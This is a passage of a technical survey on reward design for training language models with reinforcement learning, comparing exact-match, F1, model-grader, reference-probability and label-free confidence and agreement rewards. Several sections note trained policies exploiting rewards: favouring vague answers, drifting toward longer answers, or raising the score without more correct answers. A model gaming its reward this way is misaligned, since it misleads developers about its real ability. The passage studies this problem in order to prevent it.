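The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test measured exact match. If all three rewards were equally good, Jayadas and colleagues calculate a 1 in 27 chance that a given reward would come last with all three seeds, and a 1 in 9 chance that any one of them would. The result also weakens with more training. When they counted each run's full length, exact match overtook the version with the floor on the seed with the longest run, 31.8% to 30.9%. They also chose the best checkpoints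 using the test results, which inflates every score and may favour some rewards more than others.

They suggest that exact match left too many groups without reward differences. Early in training, fewer than 5% of responses matched exactly, and at that rate about 79% of groups of five would contain no match. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this remains a hypothesis, although the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients. Larger groups might have fixed the problem without F1.

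Much of the difference came from whether the policy finished its answer. On the benchmarks with linked facts, the policy trained with exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among completed attempts with two searches, the number with the highest success rate, exact match was the most accurate at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison is rough because the sets of attempts differ, but it suggests that partial credit did more to teach the policy to stop and answer than to answer correctly.

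Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite with larger policies, trained with PPO on a similar search task. Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.2% exact-match accuracy when the reward was exact match and 39.1% when it was F1. The policy trained with F1 scored lower even on F1, at 47.1% compared with 49.6% for the one trained with exact match. The differences were less than one point for the 3-billion-parameter version.

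The policy was answering a much smaller share of questions, though its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the F1 reward giving zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. The exact-match reward does the same, and training with it did not collapse, so this cannot be the full explanation. They then subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the policy did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. This raised exact-match accuracy to 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and from 28.8% to 32.1% for the smaller one. They did not add the same penalties to the exact-match reward, so F1's final lead over it may come from the penalties alone.

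Jayadas and colleagues did not see this collapse with F1, even without the format floor, and they say that nobody yet knows what predicts it. They also cite an earlier comparison at 7 billion parameters in which F1 beat exact match, so neither model size nor the choice of reward alone explains the difference. A developer who uses F1 should at least track how often the policy gives an answer, and reward a missing answer less than a wrong one.

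Overlap did much worse on exam answers. The preprint by Su and colleagues tests Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. When no text repeats a word, it ranks answers in the same order as F1. On ExamQA, models trained with it scored 20.3% using REINFORCE, against 24.2% with the pass-fail rule; 21.4% using REINFORCE++, against 25.0%; and 16.6% using RLOO, against 26.3%. On school mathematics, the REINFORCE model scored 41.7%, below the untrained policy's 43.4%. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words lowered the reward for correct answers, since the mathematics references average 34 to 54 words and often include explanations.

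An affordable model grader makes overlap rewards largely unnecessary. Wan and colleagues replaced an F1 reward with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, and their 7-billion-parameter search agent improved substantially. They evaluated the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more expensive model from the same family. It agreed with the training grader on 97.6% of answers, so some of the gain could reflect errors the two models share. However, the researchers checked 100 of the evaluator's judgments by hand and found strong agreement with their own. The questions had short, factual answers, which they consider simple to grade.

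### Partial credit, confidence and scale

Partial credit can make a vague answer the best choice. In the kidney table, the grader gives "acute kidney injury" 0.30. Suppose that a specific diagnosis earns about 1 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. If the policy names the right disease with probability $q$, being specific earns more on average only if

$$q + 0.05(1-q) > 0.30$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 26%. On harder cases, training favours the vague answer. The policy then makes fewer attempts at a specific diagnosis, so it has fewer chances to learn the right one. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analyse the same trade-off for checklist scores, where averaging several judgments reduces noise but also rewards incomplete responses. If an incomplete diagnosis is useless in practice, the grader's instructions should tell it to reject one, and the developer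 should check that its probabilities for such answers are close to zero.

A grader's probabilities may also be poorly calibrated. When a grader is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. A grader can give sensible yes-or-no verdicts and still have misleading probabilities. When Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a soft grader without fine-tuning it, accuracy on ExamQA ended at 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both below the untrained policy. They attribute this to underconfidence, because the grader gave correct answers very low probabilities.

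With GRPO, however, the same grader led to 27.1% accuracy, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter grader. This partly fits their explanation. If a grader gives right answers 0.03 and wrong ones 0.01, RLOO's signal becomes very weak, but GRPO removes the scale and keeps the ranking. Still, a weak signal should have left the RLOO policy near its starting accuracy of 15%, not close to zero, so something else must also have gone wrong.

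Fine-tuning on the larger model's verdicts probably helped because the training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the small grader's probability equals the share of similar answers that the larger model accepts. This calibrates the grader to the larger model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Before training a policy, a developer can sort a few hundred expert-labelled responses by the grader's score and check whether higher-scored responses are more often correct. Checking the ranking within each question is also useful, because GRPO and RLOO compare only responses to the same question. A grader that gives a reworded diagnosis 0.6 and the exact phrase 0.99 still trains the policy to copy the reference's wording, even if both would pass.

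GRPO ignores the scale of the scores, which is a weakness when the differences between them are meaningless. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, and the grader gives one of them 0.02 and the others 0.01. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and -0.58 for each of the others. The advantages would be the same if one diagnosis were correct and the other three were wrong. A pass-fail grader would normally reject all four answers and cause no update.

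Soft scores are almost never exactly equal, so with GRPO nearly every group produces a full-sized update, even when the scores differ only because of punctuation or length. Random differences add noise, but if the grader gives longer answers slightly higher scores, for example, it consistently pushes the policy towards longer answers on every question the policy cannot solve.

Wan and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that drops the division by the standard deviation, along with a correction for length, and found no clear improvement. But they appear to have used pass-fail rewards, for which the problem is much smaller. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is never below 0.33, so the division enlarges differences at most threefold, compared with about 230 times in the example with four wrong answers.

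Su and colleagues' results don't show how much harm this does, because GRPO had both the smallest gain from soft scores (with the large grader) and the largest (with the small one). RLOO avoids the problem without extra computation. A developer who prefers GRPO can skip groups whose scores differ by less than some minimum, such as 0.05, or round the scores to a few levels before calculating advantages. But rounding can push close scores further apart if they fall on different sides of a boundary, as 0.049 and 0.051 might.

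## Verifier-free rewards from the probability of the reference answer

A reference-probability reward measures how likely the policy is to write the reference answer after its own reasoning. It therefore needs no grader, but it does need a reference answer for every question, unlike reference-free confidence rewards.

### From reasoning to reward

The training software keeps the reasoning in each response but replaces the policy's final answer with the reference answer. It then runs the policy once over the combined text. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, so this pass yields the probability of each reference token. The step is fast because the policy generates no new text. *NOVER* (2025), which applies the idea to free-text tasks, reports that the step takes about 5% of training time.

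Models process text as tokens, so the reasoning and the reference answer should be joined at a token boundary. If the software cuts the text in the middle of a token, the policy receives a sequence that it would never have produced itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the reasoning just before the last character of the opening answer tag, where the usual tokenizers always have a boundary. When they cut after the full tag instead, training became unstable.

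The published methods differ mainly in how they combine the token probabilities into one number. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th of $T$ reference tokens, and let $P_i$ be the product of these probabilities given the reasoning in response $i$.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability | $P = \prod_t p_t$ | VeriFree |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | RLPR |
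| Log-probability | $\log P = \sum_t \log p_t$ | Several |
| Log of the group's average probability | $\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_i P_i$ | JEPO |

Zhou and colleagues developed VeriFree. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization). A common variant divides the log-probability by $T$, which changes how much each question counts but not the ranking of its responses.

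The choice matters even for a three-word answer, as the table below shows for the earlier kidney patient, whose reference answer is "acute interstitial nephritis". Each row gives the probabilities of these words after one response's reasoning. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reasoning behind response | Probabilities of the three words | Full probability | GRPO advantage | Mean | GRPO advantage | Log-probability | GRPO advantage |
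|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acute interstitial nephritis | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.85 | +1.71 | 0.95 | +1.72 | -0.17 | +1.37 |
| B: drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis | 0.20, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.16 | -0.31 | 0.66 | -0.39 | -1.84 | +0.38 |
| C: acute kidney injury | 0.90, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.04 | -0.65 | 0.63 | -0.61 | -3.15 | -0.40 |
| D: acute glomerulonephritis | 0.90, 0.01, 0.95 | 0.01 | -0.75 | 0.62 | -0.71 | -4.76 | -1.35 |

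All three rewards rank the responses sensibly, but only the log-probability gives the correct paraphrase B a positive advantage, because a logarithm enlarges the differences between small probabilities. The mean gives B and the wrong diagnosis D nearly the same score. Once the words "acute interstitial" are in place, "nephritis" is easy to predict regardless of the reasoning, and its high probability counts fully toward the mean.

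NOVER uses ranks instead. It calculates the perplexity of the reference, a measure of how surprising the tokens are, with an extra correction for the number of reasoning tokens $L$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t \log p_t}{T\,(1+\log L)}\right)$$

The software ranks the responses in a group from lowest perplexity to highest. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, only the best response earns the reward of 1. For open-ended tasks, the reward falls in even steps down the ranking. Ranking stops a few extreme values from dominating, but the reward then doesn't reflect how good the top response is. In a group of eight, the sole winner gets an advantage of +2.65 from this reward even if all eight lines of reasoning point to the wrong disease. Because of the length correction, if two responses make the reference equally likely, the one with longer reasoning gets the lower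 perplexity and wins. NOVER partly offsets this with an efficiency reward, which is the share of other responses that are both longer and higher in perplexity.

The policy also has to learn to write the answer itself. VeriFree does this with a supervised term, so the update for response $i$, with reasoning $z_i$ and reference $a^*$, is

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x) + P_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_i)$$

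The supervised term trains the policy to write the reference answer after this reasoning, with a weight proportional to the probability the policy already gave that answer. With the log-probability reward, the same term has a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues object that if a model reasons its way to 7 apples when the answer is 6, a fixed weight trains it to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. *RLPR* has no supervised term and applies the reward to the whole response, including the policy's own answer, so it also reinforces a wrong answer that follows well-scored reasoning.

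### The same target as exact match, with less noise

VeriFree has a simple justification. Suppose that only one string is correct and that the policy samples its answer $a$ in the usual way. After reasoning $z$, the average exact-match reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

which is VeriFree's reward. If the policy would write the reference 30% of the time, exact match pays 1 on three occasions in ten and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.21. VeriFree pays 0.30 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same expected update and that VeriFree's is never noisier. As with grader probabilities, this holds for leave-one-out advantages, which VeriFree uses, but not for GRPO's.

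Since its target is exact match, VeriFree also has exact match's false negatives. It can distinguish a correct paraphrase from a mistake only through the probability of the reference wording given the reasoning. To test how much this matters in mathematics, Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent forms of each answer. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these gave slightly better results than training with one form. The effect could be larger in medicine, because mathematical answers have few common forms.

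### What happens as the reference gets longer

If the reward is the product of the reference answer's token probabilities, it shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. The table shows each reward when the policy gives every reference token a probability of 0.9, which would be an excellent prediction for ordinary prose.

| Reference length | Full probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
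|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.73 | 0.90 | -0.32 |
| 7 tokens | 0.48 | 0.90 | -0.74 |
| 20 tokens | 0.12 | 0.90 | -2.11 |
| 100 tokens | 0.000027 | 0.90 | -10.5 |

Training depends on the differences in reward within a group, and these also become tiny. If better reasoning raises the probability of every token in the 100-token reference from 0.90 to 0.91, the full probability rises by only 0.00005, while the log-probability rises by 1.1. GRPO's scaling would restore the size of the reasoning update, but VeriFree's supervised term would stay tiny because it is weighted by the full probability.

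Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. After this filter and a model's check for poor questions, about 61,000 examples remained. Many diagnoses would be short enough to include, but a legal conclusion with its grounds would be too long.

RLPR's mean token probability needs no such filter, and it is less sensitive to a single unlikely word. If one token of three has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05 and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the sequence likelihood falls fivefold, but the mean only falls from 0.55 to 0.54. Replacing the mean with sequence likelihood in RLPR, while keeping the longer references, lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, which is below the untrained model's 41.4%.

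RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. GRPO would cancel the subtraction alone, because the subtracted amount is the same for every response to a question. The clipping changes the update by giving zero reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less likely than no reasoning does. Leaving out this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. A filter skips questions whose rewards barely differ within the group, because GRPO enlarges tiny, meaningless differences. The filter's threshold follows the recent average. Removing this filter lowered the score by 2.9 points.

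### Comparisons with model graders

VeriFree and RLPR both did slightly better than General-Reasoner's 1.5-billion-parameter model grader in their developers' own tests. In a later comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026), VeriFree did worse than a model grader.

| Tested by | Policy and test | Model grader | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
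| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 63.0% | 63.5% | |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 65.9% | 67.2% | |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 37.1% | 38.0% | |
| *RLPR* | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 55.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| *RLPR* | Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 52.0% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 63.7% | 58.7% | |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 67.3% | 65.4% | |

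VeriFree's gains for the 8-billion-parameter policy were uneven. It beat the grader by 7.6 points in computer science, 3.5 in mathematics and 1.9 in law, but was 0.6 points behind in health. When Xiao and colleagues compared it with exact match, it did better on average after training on mathematics but worse after training on general questions. The second result is surprising if the two methods differ only in noise. An implementation detail may have mattered, and RLPR's researchers found one candidate, the wording of the training prompt. With one of the three prompts they tried, a smaller VeriFree policy was 8 points worse at step 400, while RLPR was about equally good with all three. Both unfavourable comparisons come from developers of competing methods, who had less reason to tune VeriFree well.

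Part of RLPR's 1.6-point lead over General-Reasoner's grader probably comes from the training setup. RLPR also trained a policy with a rule-based reward, and that policy averaged 52.6% over the seven benchmarks, already above General-Reasoner's 52.0%. RLPR's gain over the rule-based reward was 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7 for a small Gemma model and 3.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result is the most interesting because much of the evidence on these rewards comes from Qwen models.

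The RLPR paper also tested the score directly on 50 general and 50 mathematical questions, with eight human-labelled responses to each. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the general questions, the rule reached 0.61 and the model grader 0.69. The paper reports that its own reward was at least 20% above the grader, which is close to 0.9 if it means percentage points and about 0.83 if it means a relative gain. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced better scores than the grader.

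For a pass-fail checker, the ROC-AUC equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is one minus the sum of the two error rates. The grader's 0.69 corresponds to a $J$ of only 0.38, which is a weak standard to beat. The responses also came from a different model that had not been trained against this reward. The test shows that the score separates right from wrong answers before training, but a policy might still learn to raise the score without giving more correct answers.

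Removing the grader may not save computing time. Xiao and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy took 58.7 hours with VeriFree, 57.5 with the grader and 45.2 with exact match.

### Short answers and long answers under one test

The most systematic comparison is *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also used two sets of about 50,000 items with long answers, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions with written replies). Nearly all the methods used leave-one-out advantages.

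The researchers measured accuracy on the short answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and with sampling, which draws tokens according to their probabilities. The table shows greedy accuracy and then sampled accuracy, in percent, for groups of 32 responses and averaged over two runs.

| Policy and data | Binary exact match | Full probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
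|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

Every reward did about as well as exact match with greedy decoding, but the log-probability scored 7 to 13 points lower with sampling. Results were broadly similar with groups of four. The researchers ran JEPO only at that group size, and it was not clearly better than the plain log-probability.

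The sampling loss occurs because the two rewards favour different levels of confidence. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance of interstitial nephritis and a 40% chance of glomerulonephritis. A policy that gives these diagnoses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 earns an average full-probability reward of 0.60, while one that gives them 0.60 and 0.40 earns 0.52. The log-probability reward reverses the order, averaging -1.85 for the first policy and -0.67 for the second, because it heavily penalises giving the true answer a probability of 0.01. Greedy decoding outputs interstitial nephritis under both policies and is right 60% of the time, but samples from the second policy are right only 52% of the time.

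The hedging that comes from training with log-probability can be useful. On MATH, the Llama policy trained this way had a perplexity of 2.2 on the reference answers, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The perplexity was 7.1 after training with full probability and 13.9 with exact match. Hedging would be an advantage in a diagnostic tool whose probabilities a doctor might want to read, but it is a drawback when users see only one sampled answer, unless the developer lowers the sampling temperature.

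The results for long answers were very different. These answers had no checker, so the researchers measured the perplexity of the references. They compared the rewards with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the policy to write the reference directly after the question, with no reasoning. Each cell shows the perplexity (lower is better), followed by the average number of reasoning tokens, including about five for formatting.

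| Policy and data | Untrained | Full probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 / 474 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.05 / 9 | 3.04 / 9 | 3.04 / 34 | 3.04 / 5 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 / 226 | 3.27 / 225 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.77 / 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 / 134 | 4.84 / 59 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.56 / 5 |
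| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 / 84 | 3.66 / 17 | 2.46 / 15 | 2.44 / 17 | 2.45 / 17 | 2.44 / 5 |

On proofs, the policy learned nothing from the full-probability reward. This is expected, because the probability of a long reference is a product of many token probabilities and is close to zero. On instructions, the same reward made Llama worse and Qwen only slightly better. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning, but the policy almost stopped reasoning. The match is unsurprising, because with so little text between question and answer, the objective is essentially the supervised term. RLPR's mean token probability had the same effect.

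### Why the reasoning disappears

At the start of training, the reference answer is more likely directly after the question than after the policy's own reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions and compared their length with the log-probability of the reference. Within a question, longer reasoning tended to make the reference less likely. Pooling all the proof questions hid this trend, but only differences within a question affect the advantages. Reinforcement learning therefore shortens the reasoning. On proofs and instructions, the reasoning never grew back. On the short mathematics problems, it also shrank at first under log-probability rewards but then grew back, presumably because the policy could not get those answers right without it.

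The researchers tried strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model and adding a penalty for every token below a minimum length. Both kept the reasoning long but made the reference answers less likely. They also trained a "warm-start" model to write the reference answer after its own, often unhelpful, reasoning. When training started from this model, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity was still no better than with supervised fine-tuning.

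They offer two possible explanations and consider neither complete. Long reasoning may take longer to train because it is hard to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. Or a long answer may give the model room to reason internally as it writes, so separate reasoning adds little.

The measure itself may be part of the problem. Most tokens in a written proof reflect the author's phrasing, notation and order of presentation, which reasoning about the mathematics cannot predict. A policy could find a better proof and still make the reference text less likely. Nobody checked whether the trained models' proofs were correct, so the experiment shows only that reasoning did not help predict the reference text, not that it failed to help write a good answer.

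### Evidence that reasoning can survive

Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does beat supervised fine-tuning on long proofs, also measured by likelihood. Their method starts from a different target. The plain log-probability reward maximises the average of $\log P_i$ over lines of reasoning. What a developer presumably wants is a high overall chance of the reference, which is the logarithm of the average $P_i$. Jensen's inequality says that the average of the logarithms is never larger:

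$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

JEPO narrows the gap by averaging over the group before taking the logarithm, and the bound gets tighter as the group grows. For the advantage of response $i$, it subtracts the same quantity calculated without that response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} P_j \;-\; \log \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P_j$$

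Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one response in a group of four and 0.001 after each of the other three. With plain log-probability rewards and leave-one-out advantages, the good response gets +6.80 and each of the others gets -2.27. With JEPO, they get +5.42 and -0.29. JEPO hardly penalizes a failed attempt when another has succeeded, which should be better for a policy that is still exploring.

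That difference did not preserve the reasoning in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, although Llama kept 34 tokens of it on proofs with JEPO, more than with any other reward it learned from. They point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning on long answers may therefore help only after far more training than most developers would give a run that looks no better than supervised fine-tuning. The two studies don't show whether the longer training or some other part of the setup caused the different results.

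*NOVER* also reports gains over supervised fine-tuning, this time in task scores. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on seven data sets, including general questions, stories about social situations, emotional understanding and translation. They removed reference answers of one sentence or less from NaturalReasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Untrained, with a prompt to reason | Supervised fine-tuning | NOVER | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
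|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalReasoning | 31.2% | 27.5% | 38.2% | 29.9% |
| Social stories | 33.5% | 37.9% | 50.8% | 67.7% |
| Emotional understanding | 38.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 1.6% | 23.3% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Average of all seven | 34.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 46.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning was a weak baseline on some of these tasks, and on NaturalReasoning it left the model below its untrained score of 31.8%. Still, the average gain of 8.4 points suggests that reasoning can help on long answers. NOVER differs from the plain log-probability reward in several ways that might protect reasoning. It uses ranks, and its penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, a hundred times the weight that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used on their short answers. It also calculates perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the policy, so the scoring does not shift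 at every step. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not include NOVER in their comparison. A developer with paragraph-length references should still log reasoning length from the first step, because the collapse is fast and the reward keeps improving throughout.

### Correct answers in other words

Even with short references, these rewards favour the reference's wording. In the kidney table, B's reasoning is as good as A's, but it earns a full probability of 0.16 instead of 0.85 because it leads towards a different name for the same disease. Over many questions, the policy learns the reference writer's wording habits along with the medicine. That may be harmless on an exam, but it needlessly narrows the range of answers from a model that advises patients or drafts text.

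*DARL* adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward for answers that differ from the reference. Let $r^*$ be the mean token probability of the reference after the policy's reasoning, and $r_a$ that of the policy's own answer. The reward is

$$\alpha\, r^* + \beta\, \Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\left\{\Delta \le \frac{r^*}{\gamma}\right\}, \qquad \Delta = \max(r^* - r_a,\, 0)$$

The idea is that if the reasoning makes the reference and the policy's own answer almost equally likely, the two probably mean the same thing. But the bonus is zero whenever the policy gives its own wording a higher probability than the reference, as in B's case. It rewards the policy for trying an unusual phrase when the reference was more likely. The bonus is also at most a thousandth of $r^*$ with the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$.

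The reported gains are surprisingly large for such a small term. Qwen2.5-7B trained with DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 50.0% for RLPR, and 46.5% compared with 37.0% on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing. Almost all of the gain on the reasoning benchmarks came from one competition, AIME 2024. On the second set, the paper's ablation suggests that the bonus accounts for only part of the gain. A policy trained without it scored 42.4% on the English logic puzzles, against 43.9% with it, while the main comparison lists RLPR at 31.9%. On writing, the gain was about three points as scored by a critic model. The most relevant evidence for paraphrases is that DARL's policy gave higher probability to reworded references than RLPR's did. A language model wrote the rewordings, and people checked 2,000 of them.

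Xiao and colleagues address the problem more directly with Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), which scores the policy's own answer. It measures how likely the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that would also lead to that answer. For an answer $a$ and lines of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_M$ sampled for the same question,

$$\text{CER}(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)}$$

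This is a weighted average of the reference's probability, in which reasoning counts more if it makes $a$ likely. Suppose B's wording would follow A's reasoning 10% of the time and B's own reasoning 60% of the time, and almost never follows the other two. Its reward is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.60 \times 0.16}{0.10 + 0.60} \approx 0.26$$

instead of 0.16. That is an improvement, though still far below what A earns. Two wordings get similar rewards only if the policy tends to use them after the same reasoning. Xiao and colleagues show this working on the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", whose reference is "No". The policy gave ten differently worded answers to that effect, and all of them earned a positive reward, while exact match would have accepted only the bare "No".

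They also prove that CER's average over the policy's answers equals the exact-match success rate. But CER moves some credit from exact matches to answers that occur alongside them, which can be wrong. In another of their examples, the reference is 14 and the wrong answer 13 earns 0.31. They present this as partial credit for a close number, but in a medical setting the same mechanism would reward a wrong diagnosis that the policy often confuses with the right one.

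On general questions, CER did slightly better than the model grader. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.7% over six benchmarks with CER and 47.7% with the grader, and the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 52.3% and 51.8%. CER needs extra passes through the policy because it computes the probability of every distinct answer after every line of reasoning. The smaller policy took 67.4 hours to train with 16 lines of reasoning and 55.6 hours with four, the latter slightly less than with the grader. With four, it still averaged 48.0%. The general benchmarks were multiple choice, so they don't measure whether the policy had become freer in its wording.

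*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. It keeps the log-probability reward but adjusts each reasoning token's advantage by comparing the token's probability under the policy, with the reference answer in the prompt, to its probability under the starting model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer get more credit. The adjustment can change the size of an advantage but not its sign.

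In their main comparison, with a small Qwen2.5 model, the plain log-probability reward averaged 36.4% on four general benchmarks and a binary reward averaged 34.6%. Both averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science. Token-level credit raised the general average to 37.0% and the mathematics and science average to 34.0%. About half of the gain over log-probability in mathematics and science came from one small competition set, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Without the limits on size and direction, the adjustment lowered the general average to 34.3%. The adjustment does not specifically address the problem of paraphrases and could worsen it, since a token may fit the known answer only because it repeats the answer's wording. Piao and Park acknowledge that the signal may reflect such cues.

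When an answer has only a few names, a simpler remedy is to store several references and add up their full probabilities. The sum is the probability that the policy writes any one of them. If the kidney question also had B's wording as a reference, B's reasoning would earn 0.16 + 0.60 = 0.76 and A's would earn 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95. This takes an expert who knows the synonyms but no new algorithm, and the audit of reference answers before training should already have found most of the synonyms.

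## Label-free rewards from confidence and agreement

When nobody knows the answer to a question, a developer has no references to store, but can still base rewards on a comparison of the policy's responses with each other or on the probabilities that the policy assigned while writing them. These label-free rewards assume that the policy tends to be right when it is confident, or when its responses to a question agree.

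### Confidence

A confidence reward comes from the policy's own next-token probabilities, so it needs no other model. For a response of $T$ tokens, let $q_t$ be the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it sampled there, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, q_t)$ | the distributions are far from uniform |
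| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t)$ | each next token is predictable |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q_t(y_t)$ | the sampled tokens were likely |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t q_t(y_t)$ | the sampled tokens were likely and few |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which puts self-certainty in place of the usual reward in GRPO. For a vocabulary $V$, self-certainty is

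$$-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, q_t(v)\big)$$

The inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so the score mostly reflects how close to zero the policy puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 has a self-certainty of 1.27. One that gives a single token 0.90 and splits the rest evenly has a self-certainty of 1.19, although it favors one token much more strongly. Entropy, where lower means more confident, ranks them the other way, at 0.79 and 0.43. A policy that splits most of its probability evenly between "interstitial" and "glomerular" could therefore still earn a high self-certainty reward.

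### Agreement

The standard agreement reward comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The method samples 64 responses to a question, extracts their final answers and uses the most common one as the label. It then trains on 32 of the responses, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the others.

In the kidney example, each answer has one vote. The code printed in the TTRL paper would break this tie in favour of whichever answer came first, so response A or the wrong diagnosis D could win, depending on the order in which the policy sampled them.

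*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced EMPO (Entropy-Minimized Policy Optimization), which groups answers by meaning before counting them. Each response's reward is the fraction of the group in its cluster. If A and B form one cluster and C and D stand alone, the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, -1 and -1. A competent grader with the reference answer would produce the same advantages. But if three of the four responses had named glomerulonephritis in different words, each would get an advantage of +0.58, and the correct diagnosis would get -1.73.

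According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EMPO groups answers with the same meaning by matching text patterns in mathematics and, in free text, by using a small language model to judge whether one statement implies another. This brings back part of the checker that label-free training was supposed to remove. A model that tested the implication in only one direction might group "acute kidney injury" with "acute interstitial nephritis".

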